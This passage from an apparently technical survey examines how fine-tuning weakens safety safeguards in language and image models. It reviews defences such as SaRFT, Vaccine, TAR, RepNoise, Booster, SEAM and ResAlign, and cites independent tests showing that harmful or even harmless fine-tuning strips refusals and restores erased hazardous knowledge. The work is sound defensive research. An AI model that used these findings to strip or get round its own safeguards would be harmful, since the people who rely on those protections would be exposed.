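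The loss of customization is usually small, but Qwen's gain in Shakespearean English fell from 12.2 points to 6.5. Adding more than 50 safety examples made models safer but worse at the style. Models might also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The preference scores could miss this because they come from ordinary requests, though they would reveal a model that refused everything.

### Role-play

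A villain's lines can weaken refusals more than a change of format does, so Zhao and colleagues built a defence that adapts to the character. SaRFT (safety-aware role-play fine-tuning) first looks for risky examples in the role-play data. It runs the original model with a system prompt that describes the character, and again with one that also encourages unsafe behaviour. For each training answer, it computes two scores:

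s_role = log(p_role / p₀)

s_unsafe = log(p_unsafe / p₀)

p_role and p_unsafe are the probabilities of the answer under the two system prompts, and p₀ is its probability with no system prompt. SaRFT flags an example if s_unsafe is the higher of the two scores. Since p₀ appears in both scores, it cancels out, and the test is whether the unsafe prompt makes the answer more likely than the role prompt does. The more villainous characters had more of their examples flagged.

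The model then trains on all the examples, but with an added penalty on the flagged ones:

L = L_role + λD

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the customized model's predictions and the original's on the flagged examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty compares the customized model with a safe reference model, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not do. It also reduces the influence of the examples most likely to do damage, which addresses the third premise.

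The table gives the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests, after full fine-tuning on ten roles.

| Model | Original | Ordinary tuning | With added safety examples | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 82.7% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 87.8% | 95.2% |

SaRFT prevented between 56 and 82 per cent of the loss, and its role-play scores stayed within 0.3 points of those from ordinary tuning. Those scores measure word overlap with reference answers, so they might miss small changes in character, such as a villain becoming slightly too polite. Ordinary safety examples helped Llama and Qwen slightly and made Gemma worse. Perhaps they had the same weakness as in the poem experiment, because they weren't written in character.

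SaRFT needs extra computation to score every example and to compare the new model with the original. It also leaves a good deal of risk, since it prevented only half of the drop in Llama's refusals on jailbreaks.

### Training the style without the safeguard attached

Modular LoRA, which Kim and colleagues designed for image models, keeps the safeguard away from the new training altogether. It requires the safeguard to be a separate LoRA, S, added to the original weights W₀. In the ordinary order, the user trains a style LoRA, C, while S is attached:

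W = W₀ + S + C, with C trained on W₀ + S

In the modular order, the user removes S, trains a style LoRA on the original model, and then puts S back:

W* = W₀ + S + C*, with C* trained on W₀ alone

The two sums look the same, but the order of training matters because it makes C and C* different matrices. Each gradient step depends on the model's current errors, and a model with S attached makes some errors that the original doesn't. C* was trained without S, so it has nothing to reverse, but C can lower the loss by correcting the errors S introduces. That would explain why C partly reversed S in the subtraction test.

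A single weight is enough to show this. Let s be the model's position along the direction that suppresses nudity, with the original model at s = 0 and the safeguarded one at s = −3. Suppose the original setting is also the best one for removing noise from cartoons, so the loss along this direction is (h/2)s². If training starts with the safeguard attached, s follows

ds/dt = −hs, so s = −3e^(−ht)

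When ht reaches 1.1, s has risen to about −1. C has added 2, cancelling two thirds of the safeguard, even though the cartoons contained no nudity. If training starts from s = 0 instead, the gradient in this direction is zero, so C* does not change s. Restoring S then brings s to the full −3.

The further the safeguard has moved the weights, the stronger the pull back towards the original. This may be why SDD, which Kim and colleagues describe as the more aggressive erasure method, lost more of its effect than ESD in the ordinary order. The table shows the percentage of pictures with exposed body parts.

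| Safeguard | Before customization | Ordinary order, average | Modular, Pokémon | Modular, Naruto | Modular, Danbooru | Modular, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 4.5 | 17.1 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| SDD | 3.7 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Modular training kept most of the protection, and SDD produced less nudity than it had before customization. ESD still lost a little protection on the two sets that contain people. In the toy model, this would happen if a value of s above zero fit the new pictures best, which is plausible for the mildly suggestive Danbooru set. Modular training worked less well for harmful imagery in general, where the share of inappropriate pictures rose from 41.4 to 48.7 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent when training followed the ordinary order.

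Images of DreamBooth subjects scored about the same for resemblance to the training photographs as they did with full fine-tuning. Putting the safeguard in a LoRA changed the model's ordinary pictures more than a full ESD erasure did, but their overall quality was nearly equal.

The larger drawback is that someone has to handle a model with no safeguard. The developer must publish W₀ and S separately, because the user can't take S out of the combined weights alone. The user must then remember to put S back. Chatbots pose a further problem, because the change between a pretrained model and its chat version also contains much of its ability to hold a conversation. Removing that change would leave the user with a different kind of model to train. Kim and colleagues call the method an intermediate solution.

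### Merging with the original model

If a customizer has already trained the model and it has lost some refusals, it may be possible to recover them by moving part of the way back. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, averaged the weights from before and after tuning:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_before + λθ_after

This equals θ_before + λ(θ_after − θ_before), so merging just shrinks the update by a factor of λ. With a LoRA, this means multiplying BA by λ.

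Shrinking the update can help because safety and task performance need not change at the same rate. In the simple example from the discussion of curvature, the customization loss is −bs + (h/2)s², the damage to safety is (k/2)s², and training stops at s = b/h. Stopping halfway gives 75 per cent of the task improvement with 25 per cent of the damage. Real losses have more complicated shapes, and if a model's refusals disappear suddenly, that could happen before the halfway point.

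Farn and colleagues tested merging on four harmless tasks. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B before tuning, after tuning and after merging. The task score is accuracy for reasoning and code, and similarity to reference answers (times 100) for the other two tasks. The attack success rate is measured on the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote.

| Task | Task score | Attack success rate |
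|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 → 67.8 → 69.2 | 1.2% → 12.4% → 6.4% |
| Medical conversations | 52.4 → 57.1 → 57.4 | 1.2% → 38.9% → 4.1% |
| Code | 71.6 → 74.2 → 75.3 | 1.2% → 11.7% → 4.3% |
| Using software tools | 89.8 → 89.9 → 92.7 | 1.2% → 3.5% → 2.4% |

The medical model improved most, with its attack success rate on AdvBench falling from 30.06 to 0.32 per cent. The merged models were also slightly better at their tasks, possibly because the full update had overshot. Merging also restored some of the lost ability to follow detailed instructions.

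Merging needs no safety data or further training, but the customizer must choose λ. Farn and colleagues chose it by task performance on held-out data, without looking at safety. That worked well for simple averaging, but two more elaborate ways of combining the same medical models left attack success rates of 23.4 and 24.3 per cent. Each method had its own λ, so the difference may come from how much of the update each kept. Merging also helped less elsewhere, and after Qwen2.5-7B learned to use tools, it raised the attack success rate from 8.1 to 9.4 per cent. A customizer can avoid a poor choice of λ by testing both safety and task performance at several values.

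### Protecting the directions behind refusals

Merging shrinks the whole update, including parts that do no harm. A more selective method would remove only the part that weakens refusals. With g_c for the customization gradient and g_r for the refusal gradient, a projection defence replaces g_c with

g = g_c − [(g_c · g_r) / (g_r · g_r)] g_r

whenever the two conflict. If g_c = (2, −1) and g_r = (0, 1), their product is −1, so an ordinary step would raise the refusal loss. The projected gradient is (2, 0), which leaves that loss unchanged to a first approximation. The curvature of the loss can still cause damage over many steps, and anything useful that the model could have learned in the second direction is gone.

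RefusalGuard, from Asif and Amiri, applies a softer version of this idea to the model's internal activity. It leaves all the original weights frozen and trains small modules that edit the internal states in certain layers. Before training, it finds a few directions in each of those layers that help to produce refusals. If δ is an edit and P is the projection onto those directions, the loss becomes

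L = L_task + λ‖Pδ‖²

averaged over the training examples. For an edit of (3, 4), with refusal depending on the first coordinate, the penalty is 9λ. The 4 costs nothing, so the model can go on learning in that direction.

After training on three harmless datasets, Llama-3.1-8B had attack success rates between 3.5 and 5.5 per cent with RefusalGuard, roughly a tenth of the rates with ordinary LoRA. Task accuracy was about 2 points lower. These figures need the same caution as the team's baseline because the refusal detector and the harm judge often disagreed.

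Ponkshe and colleagues found that filtering an update lowers mathematics accuracy along with harmfulness, which suggests that a defence like this may also reduce task performance. Asif and Amiri's tests show a similar but milder trade-off. In the table, a strength of zero means the same editing modules were used without protection.

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Attack success rate | Task score |
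|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 78.1 |
| 0.01 | 27% | 77.9 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 77.2 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 74.9 |

The strongest penalty brought the attack success rate back to where it had been before training, but lowered the task score by 3.2 points. So the refusal directions seem to carry some useful learning, but most of what the model learned didn't depend on them. The two findings are compatible because the methods protect different directions. Ponkshe and colleagues chose directions in the weights by how far alignment had moved them, and tested up to half of all directions. RefusalGuard protects only a few directions in the model's internal activity, chosen because they affect refusals.

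Protecting a small set of directions takes less work, but fine-tuning can get around it more easily. RefusalGuard takes its directions from the original model and keeps them fixed, although the directions the model uses to refuse can shift during fine-tuning. When Asif and Amiri located these again after training, the directions had moved about a third as far with RefusalGuard as without it. The penalty also applies only to the prompts in the customization data, which are harmless, so it doesn't directly control how the edits affect harmful prompts.

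*AsFT* describes a defence that keeps updates close to a safety-related direction, the difference between the weights of an aligned model and an unaligned one. Moving along this direction preserved safety, whereas moving at right angles to it quickly did damage. RefusalGuard instead keeps updates away from its safety-related directions, which are in the model's internal activity rather than its weights. The two approaches are compatible because moving further along AsFT's direction roughly means adding more of the original alignment training, whereas an edit along RefusalGuard's directions can weaken the refusal signal. Neither method lets a customizer know in advance which directions a new task will need.

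### How Vaccine backfired

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, proposed a defence for developers to use during safety training, before any customer fine-tunes the model. They had noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the model's embeddings (its internal states) for the original safety examples. Vaccine therefore trains the model to refuse even when something shifts those embeddings. For each batch of safety examples, it finds the small shift ε that raises the loss most, then updates the weights with that shift in place. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, the shift is

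ε = ρg/‖g‖

where ρ sets its size. For g = (3, 4) and ρ = 1, the shift is (0.6, 0.8). Finding it takes an extra pass through the model, so each training step takes about twice as long.

Vaccine helped in its developers' own test with purely harmless data. After fine-tuning on film reviews labelled by sentiment, a Llama-2 model with ordinary safety training gave unsafe answers to 48.6 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 42.4 per cent for one trained with Vaccine. But a model with no safety training gave unsafe answers to only 34.2 per cent after the same fine-tuning, perhaps because it had learned to answer everything with a sentiment label. The test is therefore weak evidence that Vaccine preserves safety on harmless data.

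*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports a much worse result. The original model answered 4.5 per cent of harmful requests, and the table shows the rate after fine-tuning on harmless medical or financial data.

| Defence | Medical | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
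| SAFT with RepAnchor | 4.0% | 2.0% |

In the medical setting, Vaccine made a moderate loss of safety almost total. According to the paper, Vaccine shifted the embeddings along the gradient of the customization loss, and with no harmful examples in the data, those shifts moved the model towards harmful behaviour instead of protecting against it.

A simple model of refusal suggests how that could happen. Suppose a model answers whenever its willingness to help, b, is greater than an internal refusal signal, r. Let b = 1, with r = 0 for a question about headaches and r = 3 for a request to make a poison, so the model answers the first and refuses the second. Now train it on medical questions with Vaccine, which applies the internal shift that makes a good medical answer least likely. That shift can raise r. If it adds 4, the model can only answer the headache question by raising b above 4.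 After training, the shift is gone but b is still above 4, so the model also answers the request for poison. The same procedure applied to safety examples would teach the model to refuse despite pressure to comply. Nobody has measured whether the medical model changed in this way, so this is only a possible mechanism.

The result shows that a customizer can't safely apply Vaccine to just any dataset, but not that it fails when a developer uses it on safety data, as Huang and colleagues intended. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind when they compared SaRFT with Vaccine on role-play data. With Vaccine, refusal rates were about 9 points lower for Qwen and 20 points lower for Gemma than with no defence, but slightly higher for Llama.

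The other defences in the table had mixed results. *Mitigating Fine-tuning Risks in LLMs via Safety-Aware Probing Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAP, which guides training with a probe that has learned to recognize unsafe directions. The ICML paper reports that the probe never activates on harmless data, so its adjustments point in arbitrary directions. EWC, an older method that penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier training, helped a little in both settings. RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful content, helped with medical data but not with financial data.

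SAFT, the paper's own defence, also trains against a worst-case shift, but it looks for the shift that moves the model's answers furthest from those of a frozen safe copy. RepAnchor limits changes in the layers that drift most. With both methods, the model was slightly safer than before fine-tuning, and a model trained on code scored 0.780 on a programming test, compared with 0.720 after ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers who propose a defence have little reason to tune its rivals well, so other teams should repeat the comparison. But the gap between 99 and 14 per cent is too large for imperfect settings alone to explain, so Vaccine still looks like a poor choice here.

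### What to measure before and after tuning

Because even a defence can make a model less safe, anyone customizing a model needs to compare three versions on the same test under the same conditions: the original, one fine-tuned normally, and one fine-tuned with the defence. Without the normally tuned version, someone using the defence Vaccine on medical data would see a large loss of safety and probably blame the data rather than Vaccine.

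Safety tests should include harmful requests that match the model's new use. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting results for harmful requests both with and without style wording. A model trained to write legal documents should therefore be tested on plain harmful requests and on requests for harmful legal documents.

Refusal rates and the harmfulness of a model's output need to be scored separately. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compared three defences after deliberately poisoned fine-tuning. All three models had refused every harmful prompt before the fine-tuning, so testing at that stage would not have distinguished them. Afterwards, the model with the highest refusal rate, 50 per cent, produced somewhat less safe content than one that refused only 20 per cent of the time, so a customizer who checked only one score could pick either model as the safer one, depending on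 the score.

Testing the model on harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, also shows whether a defence has made it refuse too much. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety measurements should be grounded in what the model can still do, so the customizer should also test the model on the new task and some general abilities, and check a sample of its complete answers.

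Small tests can miss a serious loss of safety. If a model complies with none of 20 harmful requests, its true compliance rate could be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it complies with none of 330, the upper limit is about 0.9 per cent. If it complies with 5 per cent of the 330, the margin of error is about plus or minus 2.4 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. Repeating the training with another random seed shows how much of a difference is due to chance.

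For an image model, the customizer should test with both prompts that name the erased concept and ordinary prompts that don't. If the unerased model is available, customizing it the same way shows how much of any increase in the concept's appearance comes from the new training pictures. The customizer should also look at the generated pictures, because a broken model can score well on safety.

Testing during training also helps. In the ICML paper, most of the damage happened within the first 50 to 250 steps, and nudity also returned early in Kim and colleagues' image models. A customizer who saves and tests copies of the model along the way can see when safety starts to fall. Stopping at that point may not leave a usable model, but it takes less compute than finding the problem after training ends.

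## Building safeguards meant to survive other people's fine-tuning

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't make users preserve its safeguards. Some users will fine-tune the model carelessly, and a few will fine-tune it to get harmful answers. The developer does control the weights at release, and several research groups have tried to produce weights that stay safe when others train them further.

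### What tamper resistance means

Tamper resistance is a safeguard's ability to survive changes that other people later make to the model's weights. No safeguard can survive every change, since anyone with enough computing power could train a harmful model from scratch. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes an opponent with a limited budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. It defines a safeguard as tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on safety after a broad range of strong attempts to remove the safeguard. The model must also stay useful, because otherwise a developer could meet the safety requirement by overwriting the weights with noise.

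A developer who claims tamper resistance has to specify what the safeguard preserves, which changes it withstands, how much training it withstands, and how much it reduces the model's usefulness. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares this with the certification of safes. One rating means that a safe can withstand an expert burglar with common tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or a longer attempt.

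Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, measure resistance by the number of training steps an opponent needs:

t* = min{ t : harm(θ_t) > φ }

Here θ_t is the weights after t steps of harmful fine-tuning, and φ is the highest level of harm the developer accepts. A safeguard that raises t* from 50 to 5,000 means the opponent needs a hundred times as many steps, but it doesn't prevent the attack. Rosati and colleagues add three other conditions. The model should keep its ordinary abilities, the protection should extend to harmful examples the developer didn't use, and people should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes about as easily as before.

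Safeguards need different tests for careless users, who might remove them by accident, and hostile users, who will look for their weakest point. Qi and colleagues point out that a defence that fails against hostile users could still be useful if it protects careless ones.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Two models can look equally safe and differ greatly in how easily someone can retrain them. Let h be the harmful loss, which is low when a model readily gives harmful answers. One gradient step of size η on harmful data lowers it by about

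η‖∇h‖²

Suppose both models have a harmful loss of 3, but the gradient has length 2 in one and 0.2 in the other. With η = 0.1, the first step lowers the loss by 0.4 in the first model and by 0.004 in the second. An ordinary safety test would not detect this difference because it only measures current answers.

The main idea behind tamper-resistant training is to simulate the later fine-tuning and improve the model according to the result. This gives an objective with two levels:

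inner level: θ′ = FT(θ)

outer level: minimize A(θ′) + λR(θ) over θ

FT is someone else's fine-tuning, which turns the developer's weights θ into θ′. A measures how dangerous the model is after that fine-tuning, R measures how much ordinary ability the released model has lost, and λ balances the two. Researchers call this approach meta-learning, and they usually use it to find weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. Here the developer wants weights from which the model learns harmful tasks slowly.

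### TAR step by step

TAR (tampering attack resistance), the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, follows this plan closely. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct both to suppress knowledge useful for weapons and to protect the model's refusals.

1. The developer adds an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this pushes the model's internal states for hazardous text towards random vectors.
2. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy as an opponent might, for 64 steps, with a kind of fine-tuning picked at random from a prepared set.
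3. A tamper-resistance loss measures how dangerous the copy has become. For hazardous knowledge, this loss is low when the copy's predictions about hazardous text are very uncertain. For refusals, it is the DPO loss, which is low when the copy prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.
4. The developer calculates the gradient of that loss at the copy's weights and uses it to update the original model.
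5. The same update includes a loss on ordinary text, which keeps the model's predictions good and its internal states close to what they were.
6. The developer discards the copy and starts again from the updated model, 750 times for hazardous knowledge and 100 times for refusals.

In the fourth step, the copy's weights are θ′ = θ + Δ, where Δ is the total change from the simulated fine-tuning. Because Δ depends on the starting weights θ, computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through the whole simulated run. TAR avoids this by treating Δ as fixed. Even with this shortcut, 750 updates with just one simulated run each would involve 48,000 simulated steps.

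The choice of loss in the third step made a large difference. Earlier work had tried to maximize the opponent's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply at the start of the simulated run, but the loss soon fell again. When they rewarded uncertainty instead, the model eventually learned to block the opponent throughout the run.

The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over up to 26 attempts to restore the knowledge. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

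| Hazardous subject | Undefended | TAR before | TAR after | RMU after | Other subjects, undefended | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

RMU's effect almost disappeared after fine-tuning, while TAR's mostly remained. But the biosecurity version of TAR lost 12.6 points on other subjects, about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing.

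TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals, the safeguard that harmless customization usually weakens in chatbots. After five kinds of deliberate fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 63.9 per cent with TAR (the paper's text gives 61.7) and 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model. TAR also considerably lowered the model's conversation score, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### RepNoise, Booster and SEAM

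RepNoise, the method of Rosati and colleagues, simulates no later fine-tuning. It tries to destroy the internal representations that a model would need to give harmful answers, so that little remains for an opponent to recover. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_harmless + αL_noise − βh

The first part preserves the model's ordinary ability. L_noise is low when the model's internal states for harmful text look like random noise, and the minus sign before h means that training makes the model predict harmful answers badly. Lowering the probability of harmful answers was not enough, because the earlier layers still carried the information.

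Deliberate fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With the RepNoise defense, the score reached only 0.08 to 0.13. More refusal training provided no resistance. RepNoise also gave no protection when Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers while applying it, which suggests that a durable change has to include the model's early layers. The defended model kept its scores on general tests and learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did.

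The protection was narrow, though. Rosati and colleagues report that stronger fine-tuning or harmful questions from a different dataset could defeat it. Harmless training could also weaken it. After the model had learned one of the five writing tasks, deliberately harmful fine-tuning raised its harmfulness to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without the harmless training. The other four tasks had no such effect.

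Booster leaves the harmful representations in place and tries to make the model slow to learn from harmful data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, add one term to the ordinary safety loss f:

f(w) + λ[ h(w) − h(w − α∇h/‖∇h‖) ]

The bracketed term is how much one simulated step of length α on harmful data would lower the harmful loss. To a first approximation it equals α‖∇h‖, so Booster steers the model toward weights where the harmful loss is flat. Unlike Vaccine, the same group's earlier defence, Booster uses harmful answers as well as refusals. Huang and colleagues report average harmfulness scores up to 17.26 per cent lower than with Vaccine and up to 20.08 per cent lower than with RepNoise.

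Booster is meant for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data, some of which may be harmful. In preliminary tests, fine-tuning on labelled film reviews hardly affected harmfulness, so the paper concentrates on harmful examples. But keeping h, the loss on harmful examples, flat should also give some protection against harmless ones, because a small step of length s can lower h by at most about s‖∇h‖, whatever data produced the step. Over a longer run this limit no longer holds, because the gradient can grow as the weights move.

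With SEAM, an opponent can still train the model on harmful data, but doing so should ruin it. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless answers, g_h and g_b, point in opposite directions. They do this by adding the cosine of the angle between them to the loss:

L = −log h + αL_refusal + β cos(g_h, g_b)

Suppose g_h = (1, 0) and g_b = (−0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine of −0.6. A step of size 0.1 on harmful data then raises the harmless loss by 0.06, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it learns harmful ones. The term with h makes harmful answers harder to learn, which gives the damage more time to build up, and L_refusal keeps the model refusing.

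Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's scores on general tests by less than one point, and the model learned most harmless tasks about as well as the original. Strong harmful fine-tuning left it with low harmfulness scores and a general score below 30 per cent, close to guessing on some tests. Weaker harmful fine-tuning changed neither score much. But in one test on kinds of harm that SEAM hadn't trained on, harmfulness reached 11.7 per cent while the general score stayed at 49.7. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised when these figures exceed 10 and 30, so the attack succeeded by their definition, although the undefended model's harmfulness was higher, at 27.1 per cent.

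Opposed gradients should help careless users too, because a small training step on harmless data then raises the loss on harmful answers, making them less likely. Wang and colleagues tested a similar case by fine-tuning the original model and SEAM on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original model's refusal rate on truly unsafe requests fell from 100 to 90 per cent, while SEAM's fell to 98 per cent. Their test with ordinary instructions is less informative because even the undefended model became no more harmful.

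### ResAlign and the Moreau envelope

For image models, the closest match to the problem of harmless customization is ResAlign. Li and colleagues developed it after finding that erased nudity returned when they fine-tuned models on harmless pictures. Let S be a safety loss that is low when the model draws sexual content badly, and R a loss that is low when its other pictures stay as they were. ResAlign minimizes

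S(θ) + αR(θ) + β[ S(θ*) − S(θ) ]

where θ* is the weights after simulated customization. The bracket is the amount of safety that customization destroys, so the model has to be safe now and also lose little safety later.

Minimizing the bracket requires knowing how a change in θ would change θ*. Following every step of the simulated training backwards takes too much memory, and TAR's shortcut ignores the effect of θ on the path. ResAlign uses an approximation between these two. Customization usually lowers its loss L without moving far from the original weights, so Li and colleagues treat θ* as the point that minimizes

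L(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2γ)

over θ′. The lowest value of this expression is known as the Moreau envelope of L. The second term is like a spring that ties the customized weights to the original ones, and a larger γ makes the spring weaker.

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇L(θ*) + (θ* − θ)/γ = 0. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ shows how θ* responds when θ moves. If g is the gradient of S at θ*, and H is the matrix of curvatures of L there, the gradient that ResAlign needs is

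x = (I + γH)⁻¹ g

The developer measures which change to the weights would make the customized model safer, then shrinks that change in directions where customization pulls the weights strongly. Adjusting the starting weights matters less in those directions, because training will move the weights to much the same place anyway.

Inverting such a large matrix is impractical, so ResAlign starts from x = 0 and repeats x ← g − γHx five times. With a single weight, γ = 1, H = 0.5 and g = 1, the exact answer is 0.667. The five rounds give 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.688, whereas TAR's shortcut would give 1. If H were 2, the rounds would give 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11, moving further each time from the exact answer of 0.333. The calculation therefore works only where γ times the curvature is below 1. Li and colleagues found that larger values of γ made the calculation less stable.

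### Results after harmless customization

ResAlign cut the original model's nudity rate from 36.0 to 0.1 per cent. The table shows the rate after customization on two sets of harmless pictures. For the comparison, Li and colleagues adapted IMMA, an older method for preventing a model from learning chosen concepts.

| Method | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 16.6% | 22.1% |
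| Meta-unlearning | 11.3% | 15.2% |
| IMMA | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| ResAlign | 1.9% | 6.9% |

Four popular ways of personalizing the model, including DreamBooth and LoRA, left the rate at 0.5 per cent or lower. The personalized pictures resembled their subjects nearly as closely as the original model's did, though faces lost the most likeness. ResAlign also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, SDXL and two models from the user community, with rates of 3.1 to 8.7 per cent after customization.

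Most of the benefit came from varying the simulated customization. Without any of ResAlign's components, the rate after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 22.7 per cent. Adding the Moreau calculation lowered it to 18.3, simulating many datasets lowered it to 3.2, and varying the training settings lowered it to 1.9. A developer who simulates only one kind of customization may get a model that resists only that kind.

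These low rates may partly reflect distorted pictures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their safety loss can make the model produce mosaic-like pictures for sexual and related prompts, and a detector will find no nudity in those. When they used ESD's loss instead, which should give more natural pictures, the rate was 6.1 per cent before customization and 8.2 or 11.8 per cent after it. In the main tests, the rate for ESD alone had risen by 10 to 15 points. The comparison is rough because the customization methods differed, but it suggests that ResAlign's resistance doesn't come only from distorted pictures.

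Li and colleagues attribute the resistance to flatness. If customization moves the weights a small distance in a random direction, the average rise in S is proportional to the sum of its curvatures, so penalizing the rise favours flat regions. But this argument assumes that opposite movements are equally likely, so that the slope of S cancels out. It accounts for noise in training but not for a steady push towards the old behaviour, which Kim and colleagues' subtraction experiments suggest can occur. Flatness alone also did little for the safety-tuned Llama models that Guo and colleagues tested.

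### Meta-unlearning

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, start from the observation that a model can relearn an erased concept with help from related ones. A model without nudity still knows how to draw skin. Their method leaves skin alone as long as nobody tries to restore nudity, but makes the model lose it if someone does. For a small simulated step of size τ on the erased concept, their added loss is approximately

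−L_e + τ‖∇L_e‖² + τζ(∇L_e · ∇L_k)

where L_e is the loss on the erased concept, L_k is the loss on content the model should keep, and ζ sets the strength of the last term. Minimizing the first term makes the model draw the erased concept badly. The second makes relearning slow, much as Booster does, and the third makes the gradients oppose each other, as in SEAM.

Gao and colleagues simulate only deliberate relearning, which may be why their method, meta-unlearning, did worse than ResAlign after harmless customization. Li and colleagues, who developed ResAlign, also point out that meta-unlearning used one fixed dataset and configuration in its simulations. Their experiment with varied data supports this explanation, although they ran the comparison, which gave ResAlign an advantage.

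### What independent tests found

TAR and RepNoise performed much worse than first reported when Qi and colleagues retested them in 2024, using the models the defences' developers had released. The original tests of RepNoise had removed all randomness. When Qi and colleagues repeated tests from each paper several times with randomness, some runs defeated the safeguards almost completely. For TAR, the most successful attack in each test recovered more than 60 per cent accuracy on biosecurity questions, compared with about 25 to 45 per cent in the original paper.

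A good average score had hidden some of this weakness. An earlier version of the TAR paper counted 28 fine-tuning attacks, but 20 of them used the same approach and data with different settings. One common kind of fine-tuning had already broken most of the safeguard in the original results.

Harmless data also undid both defences. A small set of harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on biology text that contained none of the hazardous material largely restored its accuracy on hazardous questions. This text couldn't have taught the model what it was supposed to have forgotten, so the model must still have had the knowledge. An early TAR model revealed some of it without any new training, scoring about 25 per cent when graded only on the letter of its answer but more than 45 per cent when people read its full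 replies. Qi and colleagues therefore warn against describing such methods as unlearning.

In February 2026, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues published a much broader test, *TamperBench*, which subjected 21 open-weight models, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, they searched for the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. That limit excludes models that stop refusing only because they have broken down. Harm scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect how specific and convincing an answer is.

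Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most damaging kind of tampering. The six deliberate fine-tuning methods averaged between 0.76 and 0.84, and harmless fine-tuning had a smaller but visible effect. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights were almost equally vulnerable, averaging 0.82 to 0.85 across the malicious methods. Further training after pretraining seemed to make Qwen3 models slightly less vulnerable and Llama 3 models slightly more vulnerable. Larger size gave no protection either, as Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under one method, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

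The model defended with TAR had a worst harm score 0.12 below the undefended model's, but its general score had fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests apart, did not change the average harm score under malicious tampering. After harmless fine-tuning, however, the CRL model averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

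Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Booster, CRL and two others changed the average under malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on the two chat models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. Two defences ruined the Llama models' general scores and prevented little harm.

The defences worked better against weaker tampering. With much less training and only a few bad examples in an otherwise harmless dataset, tampering raised Qwen3-8B's score to 0.56 without a defence and to only 0.07 with a carefully adjusted version of Booster. On Llama-3-8B, the same approach lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. These runs resemble an accident more than an attack, so Booster may be useful for customers who don't check their data well. Against full-strength tampering, even the adjusted defences left scores of at least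 0.82.

A different benchmark shows how hard it is to combine safety and usefulness in one number. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure both throughout fine-tuning, multiply them at each point and add up the results:

TRI = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

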